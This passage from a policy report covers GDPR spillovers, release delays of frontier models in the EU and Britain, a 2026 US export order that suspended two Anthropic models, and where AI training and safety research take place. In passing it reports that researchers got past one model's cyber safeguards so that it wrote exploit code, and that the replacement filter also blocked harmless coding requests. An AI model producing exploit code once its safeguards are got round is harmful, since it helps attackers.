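Companies could also limit the GDPR's protections to Europeans, and their choices varied widely. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would offer the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune instead left the European market by blocking readers there.

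About 1.5 billion Facebook users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had contracts with the company's Irish subsidiary, which would have put them under the GDPR. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved their contracts to its American company. It said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but these users lost the legal protection that came with the Irish contract. This is about as close as the GDPR comes to a clear case of relocation, and Facebook did it with little more than a change to its terms of service, without having to move offices or engineers.

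Some protections spread even when companies have not promised them. Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and Kretschmer (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites made fewer connections to outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics companies, even when the GDPR did not apply to them. This reduces tracking for visitors anywhere but does not give them a right to see or delete their data.

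AI developers' privacy policies have also adopted the GDPR's vocabulary, but a Canadian who reads about data deletion in such a policy cannot complain to a French regulator if the company does not follow it. Companies often extend the tools they build for Europeans to people elsewhere, who mostly have no legal right to insist on using them.

### Could adequacy work for frontier AI?

The AI Act has no adequacy procedure for general-purpose models. Its closest provision lets the EU make agreements under which testing bodies in other countries can carry out the required checks on certain high-risk AI systems. No government appears to have proposed a true equivalent of a GDPR adequacy decision for frontier safety.

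*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system on a global scale. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting common standards for overseeing AI. Member countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal therefore includes a finding of equivalence, a reviewer and a penalty. But its penalties are far harsher than extra paperwork for data transfers, and the United States and China would have little reason to let an outside body judge their laws.

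A smaller arrangement between Britain and the EU would need to offer something useful, such as a British finding of equivalence that lets developers send one incident report to both sides or counts an AISI test as the outside evaluation that the Code of Practice requires. The Commission could also share its confidential model reports with a British regulator under the kind of agreement that Article 78 of the AI Act already allows.

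Britain would currently struggle to meet an equivalence test. The GDPR test covers enforcement as well as good practice, and AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. An approach like the American data arrangement might get round this. Developers could publicly promise to meet EU-level safety duties, and a domestic authority could penalise them for breaking the promise. California can already fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, but it sets no minimum standard for what goes into the framework.

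The review would also have to happen much more often. A four-year cycle is tolerable for privacy law, but a developer may release several generations of models in that time. Annual reviews would be more sensible, with an extra one after a serious incident or a major change in the law. The reviewer would also need access to some of the test results, because Japan's experience shows that waiting for complaints reveals little.

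The penalty is the hardest part of data adequacy to copy. If Britain lost adequacy, thousands of ordinary businesses would face new costs and would press ministers to get it back. If it lost an equivalence finding for frontier safety, OpenAI and Anthropic would go back to filing separate reports, which they already have to prepare because they have European customers. The British government would lose more than the companies, because it would no longer see the Commission's reports. This loss would deter ministers who wanted the information but not those who wanted to regulate AI as little as possible.

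## Models delayed, withheld or switched off by country

From 2018 to May 2026, the leading American developers delayed or withheld about one in nine AI model releases from the EU. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, seems to explain most of these cases. In June 2026, an American order cut off two of the most capable models in every country, regardless of local AI rules.

### How a developer blocks a country

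Geofencing means making a model or feature available in some countries but not others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can estimate where the customer is before answering each request. If it publishes the weights, it can do little more than attach a condition to the licence.

| Method | What the developer checks | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Account country | The phone number, app-store region or address a customer gives at sign-up | People can open accounts while travelling or use somebody else's number |
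| Network address | The country linked to the customer's internet (IP) address | A virtual private network (VPN) sends the traffic through another country |
| Payment details | The country of the bank card and billing address | Free accounts need no card, and resellers pay with their own |
| Business contract | The places where a company may offer the model to its own users | The developer may see only the company's server |
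| Open-weight licence | Usually nothing after the download | Anyone who has the file can copy it or post it elsewhere |

Together, these checks stop most casual users but not determined ones. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection regulator objected, and demand for VPNs there jumped.

Whether the leaks matter depends on why the developer is blocking the country. If it wants to stay out of the EU market, it mainly has to show that it isn't offering its model there, and a regulator probably wouldn't penalise it if a student in Milan got access by lying about her location. If it wants to keep a hacking tool away from foreign spies, a single leak could be enough for them to get it.

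Business customers are harder to sort by country than individuals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that a company may reach a model through internal tools, automated agents or software that passes requests on to it. If a bank in Ohio builds an assistant on Claude and gives it to its staff in Dublin, Anthropic may see only requests from a server in Ohio.

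In September 2024, Meta released the open weights of Llama 3.2 under a licence that gave people living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The exclusion did not cover people who only used a product containing the models, so a Berliner could use an American app built on them even though a Berlin start-up could not lawfully build one. The restriction probably hurt European developers more than European consumers, and hobbyists could ignore it with little risk.

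### Counting 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest study of how often developers hold models back. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model came out later in the EU and Britain than in the United States, or not at all. They then used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay or non-release.

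GovAI found that, of 375 releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, or about 41 and 26 releases. These add up to 67, and rounding can explain the difference from the study's total of 68, so that total almost certainly counts each market separately. A model delayed or withheld in both markets would therefore count twice. If every model affected in Britain was also affected in the EU, the 68 cases involve only about 41 models.

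Each of the 375 models could have launched in two markets, making 750 possible launches. About 682 of these, or 91 per cent, happened without a delay relative to the United States.

Meta had the highest rates, with about 26 per cent of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain. One company can therefore have a large effect on the total. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, it would account for about 24 of the 41 EU cases, and the other three companies' combined rate would be only 6 per cent.

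GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main, though not necessarily the only, cause of 56 of the 68 cases (82 per cent). It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and names no main cause for the remaining three.

Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models, perhaps because faces and voices identify people directly. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* lists the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, among the reasons companies most commonly give for delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that either law had caused one.

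Public sources do not always reveal a company's motives. A developer that wants looser rules gains from blaming a regulator, and it has little reason to announce that it is short of chips. When Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU, it attributed the delay to having to "navigate its complex regulatory system", according to Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*. That may well be true, but a company lobbying against the system would say the same. The share of cases due to regulation could therefore be somewhat lower than 82 per cent.

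The study is also a poor test of the AI Act. Only ten of its 96 months came after the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and none came after the Commission gained the power to enforce them. GovAI's researchers found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026, so the duties evidently did not stop prompt launches while fines were still months away. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

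John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but a count of delays is not enough to judge whether the rules were worth them, because it weights a week's wait for a minor model the same as the loss of a major one and omits any privacy that people gained in return.

### Four products that reached Europe late

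Individual cases show how much the word "delay" can cover.

| Product | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus web app | 4 March 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 14 May 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 multimodal models | 25 September 2024 | 25 September 2024 | Withheld |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| OpenAI's Operator agent | 23 January 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 13 March 2025 |

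Claude 3 Opus is the most serious case in GovAI's data because it was then the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web app, while Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model. Developers in the EU could use Claude 3 Opus through the API from the first day. The full wait for the app was much longer than 71 days, because Anthropic had offered its chatbot to Americans and Britons since July 2023 but had not yet opened it to the EU.

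Meta withheld some Llama models from Europe after EU regulators said the company might be breaking privacy law by training on data from its social networks, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta still released Llama 3.1 in the EU because that model processed only text. The following spring, Meta launched its assistant in 41 European countries and six languages without several features, as The Decoder reported in *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*.

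Countries with lighter AI rules do not always get products sooner. Switzerland decided not to pass an AI act, but it waited as long as the EU for Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its customer's behalf. OpenAI launched Operator in Britain, Australia and Japan 20 days before the EU and Switzerland, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). The AI Act and the GDPR do not apply to a service merely because it is on sale in Switzerland. OpenAI may have grouped Switzerland with the EU because their data protection laws are similar, or it may simply have treated continental Europe as one region.

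### What Britain's lower figure means

Britain's 7 per cent is weak evidence that leaving the EU helped, because Britain's data protection law was almost the same as the EU's for nearly the whole period, and the changes Parliament made in 2025 were mostly modest. Britain's lack of a frontier AI law can't explain the gap with the EU either, if GovAI is right that the AI Act caused few or no delays.

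GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused plans to train on Facebook and Instagram posts from both the EU and Britain after regulators raised concerns. It announced in September that it would go ahead in Britain, but it did not begin training on EU posts until May 2025.

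A government can therefore get models sooner without loosening its law if its regulator answers companies' questions quickly. The effect so far has been small. The gap between 11 and 7 per cent is about 15 releases in eight years. Regulators may not have caused all of it, since a product that works only in English is more likely to be ready for Britain than for France. If all nine non-regulatory cases were in the EU, the gap due to regulation would fall to about six releases.

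Britain also had about 26 late or missing releases. Staying out of the AI Act did not prevent the ones caused by data protection law. To reduce these, ministers would need to look at the data regulator's guidance and staffing before considering AI legislation.

### Releases since August 2026

Since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, no clear case has emerged of a developer withholding a general release from the EU because of the AI Act. Europe's difficulties since then have involved models that the public cannot buy anywhere, and they result from the US government's actions in June.

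### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that find and fix flaws in important software.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. US officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release but failed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placing both models under export controls.

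Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, even one of its own employees in San Francisco. Anthropic's home government, the US, imposed this rule ten days after President Trump signed an order that made testing before release voluntary and, as Axios noted in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

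The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick's letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the lawsuit was little help in the short term because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening.

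Anthropic also disputed the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the Amazon test, every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order took a useful product from foreigners without depriving them of the ability that had worried the US government.

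Critics disagreed about who was to blame. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using American models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a kind of weapon. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this should happen through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

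### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. None of the geofencing methods described earlier would have solved this. A French engineer living in Boston has an American phone number, bank card and network address, and nothing in her requests reveals her nationality. Checking nationality would have meant collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of users, which no company could do in an evening.

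In the earlier cost model, D is the cost of treating two groups of customers differently. Here D was so high in the short run that serving nobody was the cheapest lawful choice. If the order had covered only people outside the United States, Anthropic could probably have blocked foreign addresses and kept most of its American customers.

The shutdown also affected American companies, which may have helped foreigners in the end by giving those companies a reason to complain. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the controls, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. It is impossible to say how much this influenced the government, but a ban that hurt only foreigners would have had fewer opponents in Washington.

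Reports may overstate the damage abroad. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so very few users can have come to depend on it, and older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The Next Web described British hospitals, financial firms and researchers losing tools they had built into their work, and some businesses did have to switch models in a hurry. The same order a year after release would have done far more harm.

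### What the allies asked for

Britain asked the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they would be more likely to relax the order for the whole world than for Britain alone.

After weeks of talks, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu of France said the country could not rely on the "goodwill of certain partners", ICTbusiness reported in *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada warned against overreliance on particular models.

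G7 leaders meeting in France from 15 to 17 June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or individual companies, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. The US government had made no commitment by 22 June, when Chandler (2026) described the talks in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*.

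On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. More than 100 American companies and agencies could use it again, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so a Canadian working for one of these companies regained access before the Canadian government did. The same day, OpenAI limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

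The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Fable also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had worked on with the US government. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic applied it everywhere, so a decision in Washington made the product more restrictive for a programmer in Sydney. This resembles the de facto Brussels effect, with the United States in the EU's place. Anthropic also promised American officials early access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research.

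### Europe's testers after June

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after Anthropic's original offer, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it.

AISI also did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before release, and said that comparable American bodies did get access. Three months earlier, AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch.

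Anthropic has not explained the decision. British officials fear that American companies are becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such refusals and thinks any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years is "unserious". A single refusal is weak evidence for that forecast, especially since OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only days before.

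Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling Fable in Britain. It would put less pressure on Anthropic over Mythos, which the company offers only to selected partners, because Anthropic could exclude British organisations and lose little revenue.

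### Access that no importing country could secure

Britain and the EU lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening and regained it on the same day, although in June the EU had a strict frontier AI law and Britain had none. A market-access rule lets a government keep a model out or attach conditions to its sale, but it cannot make a foreign company supply a model against the orders of that company's own government. The EU could in theory fine a developer for cutting off European customers, but a company given conflicting orders by two governments will usually obey the one with power over its executives and servers.

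Hosting the model locally would probably not have helped either. The order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so offering the model to new users from a London data centre would still have required an American licence. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but its American parent company controls Gemini, so a similar order could probably cover that model too.

Lighter regulation may still earn a country better treatment later, if Washington ever sets up a trusted partners scheme. The Commission seems to have expected pressure to relax its rules. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters in July that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". The evidence so far doesn't favour the lighter regime, though. Britain's request failed in June despite its light regulation, and ENISA later got Mythos 5 despite the AI Act. Even if a country's request succeeded, the next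 commerce secretary could reverse the decision.

GovAI reached a similar view of the risk, suggesting that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. But its method would miss much of the problem because it measures delays by comparing Europe with the United States. The June shutdown of Fable, for example, would not count as a delay.

Having alternatives protects an importing country against losing access to AI models better than any change to its safety rules. Britain's £500 million fund for domestic AI developers is far too small to pay for a rival to Claude, but open-weight models cost less. A company running Kimi K2.7 on its own computers could use it throughout June, and neither Washington nor Beijing could switch it off. If the model had proved dangerous, the company's own government would have found it just as hard to withdraw.

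## Where companies train models and do safety research

In April 2026 OpenAI paused its main data centre project in Britain and blamed regulation and the cost of energy. A week later it announced a London office with room for 544 people, when it had about 200 in the city, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. British law hadn't changed in that week, so something else must help explain why the company paused the data centre but went ahead with the office.

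A country can attract model training without attracting research, or the reverse, because the two have different needs. A frontier training run needs a huge supply of electricity, a very large number of chips and somebody willing to pay for them years in advance, but few people on site. A research team needs a few dozen people with rare skills, who can use computers on another continent.

### Where the computing power is

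About 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 per cent is in China, and the remaining 18 per cent is spread across all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. Similarly, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that almost three-quarters of the most advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Because Epoch AI's figures cover all the computing power added since 2022, a recent shift towards or away from Europe would barely change them.

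The five largest known sites are all American. The table is based on late November figures from Epoch AI. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | State | Power for computing (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
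| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI and Oracle) | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 |

China is far behind the United States in the computing capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

The largest data centers will probably remain in the United States for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the five sites with the largest planned capacity, all in the United States. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Builders have already started work on these sites, so a law that Britain or the EU passes next year will have little effect on where the largest computers are in 2028.

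These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so New Carlisle's real capacity could easily be from 740 to 1,450 MW. The database is also incomplete, covering an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

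A more serious problem is that the national shares measure capacity, which shows where companies could train a frontier model but only roughly where they do. One site can serve chatbot users, run experiments and train several models at once, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count is an even rougher guide because it gives a small data centre the same weight as Colossus 2.

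A country can host a data centre without controlling it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they can build abroad. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, such as making a component or running a service, but find only one position on Swiss soil. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. In Switzerland, a home-state rule would therefore cover more positions than a territorial rule, but in Vietnam it would cover fewer.

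### What decides where a data centre goes

American projects move faster than those in most other countries, according to the Carnegie paper, but developers increasingly struggle to get grid connections and permits, and local opposition is growing. Gulf states offer energy and capital, but Iranian authorities explicitly threatened OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi.

Cheap power gives countries only a limited cost advantage in AI computing. The World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026) models the trade in AI computing across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent. Chips make up most of the cost, and their price is about the same everywhere.

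As a rough example, suppose a 100 MW site costs $800 million a year in chips and buildings, runs all year and pays $70 per megawatt-hour for electricity. It uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so its power bill is about $61 million and its total cost is about $861 million. If electricity costs four times as much, the bill rises to about $245 million and the total to about $1,045 million. That is an increase of about 21 per cent, which is large but much smaller than the fourfold difference in electricity prices.

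Lokshin concludes that modest frictions from regulation, financing or lack of trust can cancel the benefit of cheap power. This is probably the best economic argument that law affects where companies build. But Lokshin also lists enforceable data governance, stable regulation and credible power contracts among the things buyers want, and a country with few rules may not offer any of them. An investor may prefer a strict rule that will last ten years to a lighter one that the next government might replace.

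Delay is the most expensive thing a territorial rule could cause. In the example above, leaving the chips idle for three months would cost $200 million, more than the extra electricity costs in a year. A training licence that took three months to get could drive a project away even if the application were free, unless the developer could apply during construction. A duty to write a safety framework would not delay construction, and a company that sells in the EU has to write one anyway.

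Export controls are the clearest case of law affecting where computing power is located. They restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers have made up some of the shortfall, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, or about a third of China's total. Epoch AI explains that Chinese customers can generally still rent computers outside China, subject to some restrictions. The controls therefore give a Chinese developer a strong reason to train abroad, such as in a neighbouring country with plenty of Nvidia chips. But because they are security rules aimed at a rival, they provide little evidence of how a company would respond to a safety duty that it could meet by doing more tests.

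### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

Stargate UK comes closer to testing whether regulation affects where companies build. OpenAI announced the project in September 2025 with Nvidia, the chip designer, and Nscale, a British cloud company. They planned to start with about 8,000 chips in north-east England and perhaps expand to 31,000. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, saying it would proceed once "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

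British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Building a data centre in Britain takes 18 to 24 months, and connecting one to the grid takes three to eight years. The queue for connections grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, of which data centres accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts.

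OpenAI's reference to "regulation" is less specific. Verdict reported that OpenAI had told Politico that predictable rules, including those on copyright, were central to its investment decisions. The British government had wanted to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, but it dropped the idea after musicians and other creators objected, and in late March it put off a decision. OpenAI paused the project about two weeks later, so uncertainty over copyright may have contributed.

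The copyright dispute seems less relevant to this project, because it was about training models, and Stargate UK was meant to run OpenAI's existing ones for British customers such as banks and public services. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable", since developers face similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe.

OpenAI's choice of Norway supports him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the company agreed to become an anchor customer of a new data centre there with an initial capacity of 230 MW. The first phase of Stargate UK would have used only 16 MW, if each chip needs about 2 kilowatts with its share of the surrounding equipment. OpenAI could expect much cheaper electricity in Norway, but it could hardly have expected to escape European AI rules, because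 Norway adopts most of the EU's single-market law despite being outside the EU.

There are also doubts about how serious the British plan was. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not visited a key site before announcing the project. OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before listing on the stock market. A company in that position might rather blame the host government than admit that it had announced a project too early.

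Another British project ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to AI law. In October Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer that Nscale planned to build in Loughton, Essex. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) and Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, point to problems with the electricity supply.

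Both projects were announced around President Trump's state visit in September 2025, when technology companies promised Britain £31 billion in investment. The two governments also signed a technology agreement, but talks on it later stalled. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) identifies the unresolved disputes as Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. Ministers hoping to win American investment with light frontier AI rules may therefore be offering a concession that addresses neither dispute.

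None of these companies gave a frontier-safety rule as its reason. In Britain this is to be expected, because the country has no such rule for data centres or training runs. The British cases show what can stop a project when safety law is light, but not whether a strict training licence would have stopped it sooner.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright is a better test of whether companies can escape a rule by training elsewhere, because a case can depend on where the copying happened. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to a summary on Mondaq, Stability admitted using at least some of Getty's images but disputed that it had downloaded and stored them in Britain.

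British copyright law covers copying that takes place in Britain. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty accepted by the trial in 2025 that it had no evidence the training had happened there, and that it dropped the claim. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge later insisted that her order record that Getty's claims were "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned", so that nobody could say the court had ruled on training.

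University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can put themselves beyond UK copyright law by training models abroad. This was true of Stability even though its headquarters are in London. The case shows how weak a territorial rule can be when the activity is easy to move, and training is very easy to move because companies can rent computers abroad. But it does not show that Stability trained abroad to avoid UK copyright law. Stability might well have trained abroad anyway, given where the world's AI chips are.

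The case also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to find out where a model was trained. Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim in 2023, but the judge refused, and Getty dropped the claim only after hearing the witnesses at trial in 2025. To avoid the same difficulty, a regulator enforcing a territorial rule on training runs would need records from data centres or cloud companies.

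Getty's remaining argument was that the finished model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" made abroad. A company can infringe copyright by importing such a copy. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model was not one because it did not store copies of the photographs. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about this. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

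If Getty wins, the rule would become partly a market-access rule, since offering the model for download in Britain could infringe copyright wherever the model was trained. Stability could presumably still avoid this by ending the download and keeping the website. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the online version of Stable Diffusion runs on servers abroad, so nobody imports the model when someone in Britain uses it.

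If a court rules that a model is an infringing copy, a company that keeps it on a server in Newcastle might be liable, while a competitor serving the same customers from Norway might not. OpenAI would then have a sound copyright reason to avoid running its models in Britain, though it has not publicly made this argument. A ruling meant to protect British photographers could therefore drive business away from British data centres without getting the photographers paid.

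A rule on what a model produces would be much harder to avoid. In November an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the court follows it, training Gemini in another country would not protect Google, because people in Europe would still be reading its answers there.

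### Research offices and their history

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It had only about 30 researchers there, while Google DeepMind employed about 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. The DeepMind figure includes all staff, so the two aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI was clearly starting from far behind. The small number of researchers at its planned largest hub abroad also suggests that most of its research remained in San Francisco.

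OpenAI said the London team would "own key components" of its frontier research, including work on making models safe, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. It did not say how many of the team would work on safety. Developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams, let alone how many work in each city, so the locations of research offices are only a rough guide to where safety research happens.

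OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company chose London for its talent, universities and scientific institutions, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the decision confirmed Britain as the place for AI "that is both safe and transformative", as reported in MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026). Neither credited the absence of a frontier AI law. OpenAI was willing to complain about British regulation six weeks later, though a company might still avoid saying that it likes a country because it is unregulated there.

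Most of the main research sites are older than the laws that now apply to them.

| Research site | Opened | Frontier AI law there at the time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, London | 2010 | None |
| Facebook (now Meta), Paris | 2015 | None |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | 2015 | None |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | 2021 | None |
| Mistral, Paris | 2023 | EU still negotiating the AI Act |
| OpenAI, London | 2023 | None |
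| OpenAI, Zurich | 2024 | None |

DeepMind's founders set up the company in London, and Google kept it there after buying it in 2014. By the time the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, London had several hundred people who had worked at DeepMind or studied with those who did, so any developer opening a European office had an obvious place to recruit. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and stayed in San Francisco.

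Independent safety groups have gathered in the same places. METR, which measures what frontier models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that might misbehave, are both in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI are in London. Being near the developers helps because these groups hire many of the same people and sometimes test the developers' models.

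### London, Paris and Zurich

If strict AI law drove researchers away, Paris should be doing worse than London and Zurich.

| | London | Paris | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI law | None | EU AI Act | None |
| Frontier developer founded there | DeepMind | Mistral | None |
| Local universities | UCL and Imperial, with Oxford and Cambridge nearby | École normale supérieure and Polytechnique | ETH Zurich |
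| Researcher from another EU country | Needs a visa | Can move freely | Can move freely |
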